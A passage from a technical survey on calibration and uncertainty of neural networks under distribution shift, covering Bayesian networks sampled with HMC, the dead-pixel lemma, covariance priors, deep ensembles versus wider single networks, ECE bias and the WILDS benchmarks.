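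Pixelation also caused the most striking loss of accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average of the 20-layer network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single ordinarily trained network, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images. An uncertain prediction would be reasonable for an unrecognisable image, but it is hard to defend here because people can still recognise these images easily.

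### The dead-pixel lemma

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that the training data contain no information about. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image. Black pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying them by any weight gives zero.

Let $w$ be the weight from such an input to a unit in the first layer, and $W_{-}$ all the other weights. Suppose the prior treats $w$ as independent of the rest, as the usual normal priors do. The lemma states that

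$$p(W \mid D) = p(W_{-} \mid D)\; p(w)$$

The posterior for $w$ is the same as its prior. Since $w$ has no effect on any training prediction, the likelihood $p(D \mid W)$ depends only on $W_{-}$. The joint posterior is therefore proportional to $p(D \mid W_{-})\,p(W_{-})\,p(w)$, which separates into a part without $w$ and the prior $p(w)$.

Every network that HMC samples therefore has a random weight $w$ on the corner pixel. This is harmless while the pixel stays black, but if noise brightens it, each network multiplies the noise by its random weight and passes the result on. Ordinary training instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. With a normal prior centred on zero, that setting has $w = 0$, so the pixel has no effect. In practice, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes $w$ towards zero. Networks trained without the penalty were about as robust, because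 weights usually start small and training doesn't change this one. Starting from larger weights made networks less robust to most kinds of corruption.

A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let the unit compute $h = \max(0,\, x_1 + w x_2)$, and let $4h - 2$ be the logit for class A against class B. The useful input $x_1$ is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the corner pixel $x_2$ is always zero in training, so the network gives the right class a probability of 0.88 on training images. The weight $w$ has a standard normal prior. Now suppose an image of class B has a lit corner pixel.

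| Brightness of the corner pixel | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B, ordinary training ($w = 0$) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of B, Bayesian average | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In half the sampled networks, $w$ is negative, so the unit stays off and the pixel does no damage. In the other half, $w$ is positive, and the noise adds to the unit's input just as evidence for A would. At a brightness of 6, the networks' average prediction is wrong.

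Without the kink in the unit, $h$ would be $x_1 + w x_2$, and the noise would raise the logit as often as it lowered it. Averaging would then reduce the confidence without changing the answer. Similarly, in Bayesian linear regression, such a shift makes the prediction more uncertain but doesn't change its mean. Neural networks don't have this protection, so uncertainty about an irrelevant weight can cause wrong answers.

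The data don't show what a bright corner means, so the uncertainty in the Bayesian average seems correctly calculated. But the prior it starts from is implausible. It treats a large weight on the corner as no less likely than a large weight in the middle of the digit, which nobody who has looked at the images would believe.

### From dead pixels to linear dependencies

The same argument applies to any fixed linear relation among the inputs. This matters because few real datasets have many inputs that are always zero, and those would be easy to delete. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training. The unit's input then depends on their weights only through $w_1 + w_2$, and the data don't constrain $w_1 - w_2$. Noise that affects the two pixels separately makes them unequal, so the random difference between the weights changes the unit's input.

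In general, suppose every training input satisfies $\sum_j c_j x^j = c_0$ for some constants, scaled so that their squares sum to one, and the first layer has independent normal priors with variance $\alpha^2$. Then for each unit with weights $w_j$ and constant term $b$, the combination $\sum_j c_j w_j - c_0 b$ keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, while ordinary training sets it to zero. This follows from rotating the coordinates so that $\sum_j c_j x^j - c_0$, which is zero for every training input, becomes a single input. Rotation doesn't change a normal prior with equal variance in all directions, so the lemma applies.

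Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation badly degraded the performance of the Bayesian average but not that of the ordinary network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

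A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so the dependencies that matter are those between pixels within each patch the filter covers. Moving a digit sideways barely changes these patches, and a convolutional Bayesian network performed well on shifted digits. Random noise breaks the dependencies everywhere, and it was among the most harmful corruptions.

The argument also explains why cruder methods are less affected. In a deep ensemble, ordinary training sets each member's idle weight combinations close to zero. The usual form of variational inference gives every weight a separate bell curve, so it can't represent a combination such as $w_1 - w_2$ that varies freely while $w_1 + w_2$ is fixed. It can still leave the weight of a dead pixel at its prior. On noisy MNIST digits, a fully connected network classified 70.6% correctly with ordinary training, 62.5%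 with variational inference and 43.2% with HMC, though all three scored about 98% on clean digits.

It is less certain how much of the 25-point loss on pixelated photographs comes from this mechanism. The tests used small networks because HMC requires so much computation. The researchers expect the analysis to carry over to deeper networks, mainly because noise and blur are the most damaging corruptions for both. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had offered another explanation, which is compatible with the lemma. HMC samples fit the training data less closely than ordinary networks do, so each sample is less accurate, and averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. At one level of noise on MNIST, a single HMC sample classified only about 20% of images correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network.

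### Cold posteriors

If the individual samples are too poor, one could concentrate the posterior on better ones. A cold posterior does this by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

This temperature applies to the distribution over weights and is unrelated to temperature scaling. At $T = 1$ the distribution is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the most probable weights.

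Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian networks need a cold posterior to perform well even without distribution shift, which would be a problem for Bayesian theory. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed this largely to data augmentation. Using the earlier study's code with one type of network, they found that cooling to $T = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without it. Altered copies of an image act somewhat like additional data, which would make the posterior narrower, so some cooling may be reasonable when augmentation is used.

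Cooling the posterior to a temperature of $T = 0.001$ made HMC about as robust to noise on MNIST as an ordinary network. But when Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested cold posteriors on many kinds of image corruption, the average improvement was small. Cooling helped with some types of noise but made results worse for brightness changes and stripes.

### Priors that match the training inputs

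The lemma suggests a more direct remedy, which is to give the idle directions a narrow prior. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The empirical covariance prior for the first layer's weights is

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay close to zero there too. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

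With a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on ECE and log-likelihood. Heavier-tailed standard priors, such as Laplace and Student-t, didn't solve the problem.

The new prior helped little with fog or increased brightness on MNIST, where one Bayesian network had been no more accurate than guessing while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Both corruptions raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds $c$ times the sum of a filter's weights to each of its outputs, which can switch whole groups of units off. The researchers therefore designed a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved results on fog and brightness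 but didn't help with Gaussian noise.

Each prior helps with the kind of corruption it was designed for. Neither closes the gap in every case, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the Bayesian average still did worse than one ordinary network. The covariance prior can also hurt performance. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. These pixels varied a lot, so the prior allowed them large weights. A fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the standard prior to 87.0% with the covariance prior, and its log-likelihood got much worse.

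### Cheaper approximations and disagreement between chains

If an exact posterior can do harm, a method isn't better just because it comes closer to one. Seligmann and colleagues, whose main experiments concern real changes of place and time, also measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduce HMC's predictions. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, and averaged it over the test images. If one method gives dog and cat 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

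SWAG, one of the methods, fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training. MultiSWAG is an ensemble of SWAG models.

| | Distance from HMC, clean | Distance from HMC, medium damage | Accuracy, medium damage | ECE, medium damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.172 | 0.309 | 80.5% | 0.128 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.253 | 83.8% | 0.027 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 0.232 | 77.7% | 0.047 |
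| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.228 | 80.6% | 0.032 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.116 | 0.196 | 80.5% | 0.011 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.107 | 0.186 | 83.9% | 0.117 |

Dropout and SWAG came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did, and ensembles of them came closer still. An ensemble of variational models was the closest across the levels of damage. But closeness to HMC did not reliably predict good calibration. MultiSWAG was nearly as badly calibrated as the ordinary network, though it was underconfident, like HMC, rather than overconfident. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in accuracy. A refined version of SGLD matched HMC's predictions better than the plain version did, but it classified only 76.4% of damaged images correctly, compared with 78.8% for the plain version.

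All these comparisons assume that the HMC samples represent the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) concludes that even such computationally intensive sampling doesn't represent it faithfully. Chains that had each explored the whole posterior would give nearly the same predictions. In the original study, one chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94.0% of clean images but only 86.0% of damaged ones. The original researchers acknowledge that the chains don't mix perfectly in the space of weights, but found no evidence of a failure in the space of predictions. By a standard test, pooling the chains added little variation to what each had alone for 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean images.

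The disagreement makes HMC a less certain reference, particularly on corrupted images, where the disagreement is largest. It doesn't affect the dead-pixel lemma, which concerns the exact posterior and needs no sampling. Sharma and colleagues also question whether sampling every weight is worthwhile. Across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior, they found no systematic benefit over networks in which only some of the weights are uncertain.

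### Priors that depend on the new input

In the standard Bayesian formula, a new input without its label has no effect on the posterior over weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change this by letting the prior depend on the new input $x^*$ as well as on the training inputs. They motivate the change with an example similar to the dead pixel, a feature that has the same value in all the training data, so its effect cannot be separated from the constant term.

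With two classes, their prior multiplies the weight of each candidate network by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to one of the classes for $x^*$. The factor is 0.25 for an undecided network and about 0.001 for one that is 99.9% sure. In the example with the lit corner pixel, a network that ignores the pixel gives A a probability of 0.12 and gets a factor of 0.105, so the prior weights it about a hundred times as heavily as a network that the noise has made 99.9% sure of A.

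The method trains a network as usual and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, so it doesn't sample the first-layer weights that the lemma is about. It also needs shifted inputs to learn from, and creates them by drawing many small random subsets of the training data, some of which will differ from the full set by chance.

On CIFAR-10 images with two kinds of blur or altered contrast, the method was more accurate than three distance-aware methods, including SNGP. But a tenth of the training images had the same corruption, so the networks had been trained on some examples of the shift. Slavutsky and Blei report only accuracy for these images. Their evidence on calibration comes from a synthetic problem with a single input variable, where the training data lacked the middle of the range. Their method had the lowest calibration error on that problem.

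## Larger and better single models compared with ensembles

Ensembles and Bayesian averaging combine several versions of one network design. The alternative is to use a better network. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some newer image models stayed fairly well calibrated on shifted photographs without any averaging. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a good enough single network protects as well under shift as a deep ensemble.

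### Newer image models on shifted photographs

Minderer and colleagues published calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each family being several versions of one design. Their main comparison covers 28 models from eight families. Most of these are convolutional networks, but the comparison also includes Vision Transformers, which use an architecture developed for language, and MLP-Mixers, which consist entirely of stacks of fully connected layers. The test images included ordinary ImageNet photographs, the damaged versions in ImageNet-C, newly collected photographs, renditions, and photographs selected because an older network misclassified them.

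Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but calibration declined more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling.

On undamaged photographs, larger models in a family usually had a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones. One large Vision Transformer had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.010 for a smaller one, although its error rate was much lower (11.8% compared with 19.4%). On heavily damaged photographs, the larger models were better calibrated in most families.

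On shifted data, the more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated, partly because a network's error rate limits how overconfident it can be. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. A network that gets 10% of shifted images wrong can be overconfident by at most 10 points, while one that gets half of them wrong can be overconfident by up to 50.

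Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found a similar limit on familiar data. Their networks were almost perfectly calibrated on their own training examples, and ECE rose between training and test data by no more than the error rate did. In one experiment, they trained a Vision Transformer on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. Early in training, it got more than 20% of the test pictures wrong, but its ECE was below 0.05. By the time it fit the training pictures perfectly, it had become overconfident and its ECE had approached its error rate. Networks that saw new pictures in every pass stayed well calibrated. However, the training and test pictures came from the same source. A network that does equally well on both can still fail on shifted pictures.

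It is less clear why the newer designs did better. The amount of pretraining data doesn't seem to be the reason. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences between model families either, so they suspect that architecture plays a part. But using a transformer doesn't guarantee good calibration, since even an ensemble of pretrained transformers was badly calibrated on heavily damaged CIFAR-100 images in Suteu and Şerban's tests.

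### Comparing architectures and comparing methods

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration on familiar data poorly predicted calibration under shift. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that the best models on ImageNet were also the best on several shifted datasets. The findings are compatible, partly because the first study compared methods on similar networks, while the second compared different networks.

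Some methods mainly raise or lower a network's average confidence, which can reverse a ranking by calibration error. Suppose a network has 85% accuracy and 85% average confidence on clean images, but 65% accuracy and 80% average confidence on damaged ones. Its ECE is about 0 on clean images and 0.15 on damaged ones. A second version gives the same answers with 10 points less confidence, so its ECE is 0.10 on clean images and 0.05 on damaged ones. The second version looks better under shift only because it was underconfident on clean images.

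The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident at first, and its ECE fell as the damage increased. It was trained with label smoothing, which reduces confidence by replacing the 100% target for the correct class with a slightly lower one. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, the family's ECE rose with damage, as the other models' did. In a separate experiment, the best amount of label smoothing depended on the level of damage, but after temperature scaling, networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of damage.

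Accuracy varies much more between architectures than between methods applied to the same network. More accurate architectures usually stay more accurate on shifted data, and they tend to be better calibrated there too.

The 2021 finding is also limited to Pareto-optimal models, meaning those for which no other model is both more accurate and better calibrated. Models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet remained so on the shifted datasets, but a ranking by ECE alone may not carry over. Abe and colleagues found no clear relation between ECE on familiar data and ECE on shifted data across a large collection of networks. Lehmann and colleagues found almost none among their 16 satellite-image encoders, although they too were comparing different networks. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a better basis than ECE for choosing a network.

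Minderer and colleagues also tested whether accuracy or calibration matters more to a user who can reject uncertain answers, like the hospital that sends difficult scans to a doctor. They assigned one penalty to a rejected answer and another to a wrong one. A large convolutional network with an error rate 8 percentage points lower incurred a lower total penalty than a smaller one whose ECE was better by 0.009, unless the user rejected more than 70% of the answers. Results for the other model families were similar. But this test uses confidence only to decide which answers to reject. Someone who needs the probability itself, for example to weigh the risks of a treatment, may care more about calibration.

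### A trend that depends on the number of bins

Small differences in ECE can come from the way researchers estimate it. Even a perfectly calibrated network will not be right exactly 80% of the time in a finite bin of answers given with 80% confidence. ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so chance raises it. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. In a bin with $n_i$ predictions, chance adds on average

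$$\frac{1}{n_i}\text{Var}(A - C)$$

to the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. If all the predictions in the bin have the same confidence $p$ and are perfectly calibrated, this equals $p(1-p)/n_i$. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the bias is usually greater for less accurate networks. It also grows with the number of bins, because each bin then holds fewer predictions.

The table gives the average ECE one would measure for a perfectly calibrated network if nearly all its predictions had the same confidence. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins, with 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 10,000 newly collected ones.

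| | 95% confidence | 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bins, 40,000 images | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 100 bins, 40,000 images | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 100 bins, 10,000 images | 0.017 | 0.040 |

The true ECE is zero in every case. Real predictions are spread over many confidence levels, but the bias in estimated ECE can still be as large as the differences between good models. In one family of convolutional networks, ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with the error rate, but the more accurate networks seemed worse calibrated when ECE was computed with few bins and better calibrated when it was computed with many.

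Very few bins would let overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out, so using them isn't a solution. Minderer and colleagues recommend considering accuracy and calibration together, since the choice of binning rarely changed which models were Pareto-optimal. They also found consistent relationships between the model families using the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, which need no bins. The bias in ECE is far too small to explain the increases of 0.1 to 0.3 that other studies measured on heavily damaged images.

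### The two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual explanation for the success of deep ensembles is that their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. To test it, Abe and colleagues separated this disagreement from the uncertainty that each member expresses on its own. They measured the uncertainty of a list of probabilities $p$ as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar{p}$,

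$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}(p_k)}_{\text{diversity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(p)]}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

where the variance and the average run over the members. The identity holds because the variance of $p_k$ is the average of $p_k^2$ minus the square of the average.

In the earlier ensemble, the three members give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Their uncertainties are 0.095, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.152. The ensemble's probability of 0.65 has an uncertainty of 0.455. The diversity is the difference between the ensemble's uncertainty and the members' average, 0.303.

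Averaging the members' predictions also improves the Brier score by exactly their diversity, which is 0.303 whether A or B is correct. The score falls from a member average of 0.548 to 0.245 for the ensemble if A is correct, and from 1.148 to 0.845 if B is correct.

If disagreement among an ensemble's members is a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should be higher on shifted data than on unshifted data, even when the individual members are equally unsure about the images. Abe and colleagues tested this on five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted data included newly collected photographs, pictures of the same classes from another source, and artificially damaged images.

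As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more overall on the shifted data. But on familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, they disagreed by almost the same amount. The difference was around 1% in the main examples, and in most other cases it was either a few percent or not statistically significant. Overall disagreement rose because more of the shifted images had high member uncertainty. An ensemble would therefore treat an ambiguous familiar image much like an unfamiliar one with the same average member uncertainty.

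A Gaussian process behaved differently from ensembles in a simple test. It was trained on 25 points between 0 and 5, and its variance was much larger between −5 and 0, even at the same level of noise in the data. An ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, so Abe and colleagues advise against treating ensemble disagreement as such a measure.

The exceptions included one network design for which disagreement under the strongest Gaussian noise was considerably higher than member uncertainty predicted. Results were also generally less consistent on artificial damage than on natural shifts. Ensembles had their clearest lead in 2019 under heavy artificial damage, so the test is weakest on the results that most need explaining.

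### Four small networks against one wider network

If disagreement between ensemble members isn't a special signal, a better single network might match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected by following the original procedure.

| | Ensemble of four | One wider network |
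|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The ensemble and the stronger single network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements in Brier score had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set. In statistical tests, the improvements were about as similar as those of two ensembles or two single networks with matching performance. The result was the same in a second comparison, which used an ensemble of a different design and a larger shift.

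They then looked at hundreds of single networks and ensembles. For single networks, performance on familiar data predicts performance on shifted data quite well. A model that does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts is called effectively robust. The ensembles were not effectively robust by accuracy, log-likelihood or Brier score. They did better on shifted data, but only by as much as their results on familiar data predicted. The same was true of ensembles that combined different architectures, and of Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble.

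The evidence on calibration is weaker. A straight line relating scores on ImageNet to scores on its newly collected test set explained 99% of the variation in Brier score but only 11% of the variation in a squared version of ECE. This makes it hard to predict a single network's calibration on the new test set. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles' ordinary ECE was somewhat lower than expected from their ECE on in-distribution data.

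Doubling the width of the networks brought no gain on damaged images in the 2019 benchmark, whereas WideResNet-18-4 matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10.1. These results are compatible because the wider networks in the benchmark were no more accurate, while Abe and colleagues chose one that was as accurate as the ensemble. Extra width therefore helps only if it makes the network more accurate. CIFAR-10.1 is also a much milder shift than heavy noise or blur. In the replication by Zamyatin and colleagues, an ensemble lowered ECE on the most damaged images by more than a third while raising accuracy by less than two points. A single network would need to be less confident as well as more accurate to match that.

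Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble outperforms its individual members. They recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single model to match an ensemble can be hard.

### Disagreement among larger networks

Several researchers have since found that the members of an ensemble disagree less as the networks get wider. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) began with a case where the reason is clear. He divided 24 networks that another researcher had trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers. Larger groups disagreed less because averaging reduces variance. If individual predictions have variance $v$, averages of 12 independent ones have variance $v/12$. With larger groups, disagreement also became slightly less effective at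 distinguishing house numbers from familiar images.

Grouping the 24 networks differently doesn't change their overall average, so the final probabilities and their calibration stay the same. The disagreement remains within the groups, so a comparison between groups doesn't measure it.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may similarly average over many parts of itself. He trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits at increasing widths. Wider networks were about as accurate but disagreed less, both on familiar digits and on pictures of clothing. He then extracted ten smaller networks from a single network of the greatest width, and these disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones. This fits his hypothesis, but he notes that other explanations are possible. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also reports the loss of disagreement in simple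 networks and describes the exact reasons as unknown.

Lower disagreement didn't always make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from clothing. This is possible because the ranking of inputs by disagreement can improve even while all the values shrink. A fixed threshold is less reliable, because a level of disagreement that indicates an unfamiliar input in an ensemble of small networks might never occur in an ensemble of large ones.

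Ensemble members can also agree too much for reasons unrelated to size. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining each point's information with that of its neighbours. In classification, ensembles of five gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. On two datasets with a deliberate covariate shift, the relative gains were just as small or smaller. The researchers link the small gains to neighbouring points smoothing out each other's values, which limits how far the members can differ.

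Their worst case was predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The negative log-likelihood was 2.51 for a single neural network and 2.39 for the ensemble. A constant forecast that ignored location did better, at 1.37, because the neural networks' uncertainty estimates were far too low. A Gaussian process designed for such maps scored 0.98, and its uncertainty increased away from the measured points.

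Disagreement may also track error only when the shift is large. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, Doyle (2025) used three synthetic problems about estimating the effect of a treatment. Disagreement among five networks had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their error under a strong shift, but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shifts. For Monte Carlo dropout, the correlation was 0.45 under the strong shift, 0.21 under the moderate one and 0.42 under the mild one, so dropout was less informative than the ensemble under the strong shift but more informative under the other two.

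### Ensembles that share their weights

In BatchEnsemble, all members share each layer's weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

Here $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million.

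In tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble was about as badly calibrated on damaged images as a single network and no better at detecting unfamiliar ones. It ranked a CIFAR-10 image above a photograph of a house number 88.8% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the single network and 92.4% for a deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and nearly always gave the same answers. BatchEnsemble saved memory, but it took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

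The 2020 paper that introduced BatchEnsemble had reported much better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, since the earlier study used larger networks and trained them for at least three times as long. They suspect much of the reported gain came from this extra capacity rather than from combining members, but they didn't repeat the experiment at that scale.

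Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. Its members clearly disagreed under shift. On the California housing data, the variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073. This variance rose more for the deep ensemble, to 0.386, but the deep ensemble greatly overstated its uncertainty. BatchEnsemble made errors of about the same size, and its stated uncertainty matched them more closely. On shifted census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble had the best calibration and likelihood of the four methods.

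Convolutional networks already reuse the same filters across an image, which Blørstad and colleagues suspect makes it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to become different. They acknowledge that this can't explain the failure on handwritten digits, where the network had no convolutions. The share of weights specific to individual members may also matter. Ten members added about 65% to the weights of a single network for the census data, while four members added only 0.4% for CIFAR-10.

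## Bayesian methods on real changes of place, time and population

Artificial damage such as noise or blur alters only the image. A wildlife camera in a new forest records different backgrounds, light and species, so the images and the class frequencies change together. Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) cites a method that made networks more robust on a standard image collection but consistently less robust on satellite images.

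They therefore assembled ten datasets with real shifts and divided each into domains, such as cameras, hospitals or countries. If $P_d$ is the distribution of the data in domain $d$, the training and test data are two mixtures with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions, and researchers usually report results for the domain where the model performs worst. For example, a land-use classifier was right on 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

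Koh and colleagues included only shifts that clearly reduced accuracy in their collection. Other shifts they examined, such as recognising objects seen from a car in new places, caused no appreciable drop. The collection is therefore better evidence of how much harm a real shift can do than of how much it usually does.

### Six tasks and the methods compared

Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on six of the ten datasets.

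| Task | What the model predicts | Change in the test data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Asset wealth of an area, from satellite images | New countries; worse of urban and rural areas | 19,669 |
| Animals | One of 182 species | New camera locations | 203,029 |
| Land use | One of 62 uses, from satellite images | Different years; worst of five world regions | 523,846 |
| Treated cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | New experimental batches | 125,510 |
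| Toxic comments | Toxic or not | Worst group of comments | 448,000 |
| Product reviews | One to five stars | New reviewers | 539,502 |

They compared single networks, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP, SWAG and the last-layer Laplace approximation. They also included standard variational inference and three newer variants. Rank-1 variational inference keeps one ordinary set of weights and treats as uncertain only two short lists of numbers per layer that rescale those weights. The improved variational online Newton method (iVON) gives every weight a mean and a spread, as the standard version does, but fits them faster by using the curvature of the loss. Stein variational gradient descent trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart.

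They also built ensembles of Bayesian models, such as MultiSWAG. The networks started from pretrained weights in every task except wealth prediction. Most of the variational methods treated only the last layer as uncertain.

### Signed calibration error

ECE measures the size of the gap between accuracy and confidence but not its direction. Seligmann and colleagues removed the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

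Signed error is overall accuracy minus average confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence and positive values underconfidence. The choice of bins doesn't affect it, because summing right answers and confidence over all the bins gives the same totals however the predictions are grouped.

On the animal photographs, using an ensemble of Laplace models instead of a single one reduced ECE slightly, from 0.053 to 0.046, but changed the predictions from overconfident to underconfident. The signed error went from −0.052 to +0.046.

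The signed error can understate miscalibration, because overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others. On land use across all regions, the ensemble of Laplace models had a signed error of +0.020 but an ECE of 0.059. In most of the other results, the two measures were nearly equal in size, so the models erred mainly in one direction.

### Ensembles on the image tasks

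The table compares single networks with ordinary deep ensembles on the shifted data, with the average confidence calculated from the signed error.

| | Accuracy, single | Confidence, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Confidence, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70.8% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Land use, all regions | 51.8% | 87.1% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Land use, worst region | 31.0% | 83.6% | 34.2% | 61.3% |
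| Treated cells | 8.3% | 34.5% | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0% | 77.3% | 41.9% | 76.8% |
| Product reviews | 65.5% | 72.2% | 65.9% | 71.7% |

Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on all the image tasks, but most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. In the worst region for land use, the ensemble raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered confidence by 22, but it was still 27 points too confident. The single network's confidence was 84% in that region and 87% overall, so a user who saw only its confidence would hardly notice that the region was the worst.

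As in the mixup experiments, averaging worsened the calibration of models that were already well calibrated or underconfident. On undamaged CIFAR-10 images, SWAG had a signed error of +0.042, and an ensemble of SWAG models had +0.099. Otherwise, ensembles of Bayesian models were only slightly better than ordinary ensembles. On the animals, an ensemble of dropout models reached 76.3% accuracy with a signed error of −0.008, compared with 75.2% and −0.015 for the ordinary ensemble.

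Much of the miscalibration existed before the shift. For a single network, ECE rose from 0.104 on familiar cameras to 0.140 on new ones, from 0.232 to 0.262 on treated cells, and from 0.049 to 0.067 on reviews. These increases are small compared with those on heavily damaged images. Seligmann and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, which might have removed some of the initial error. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the ensembles' advantage simple recalibration could match.

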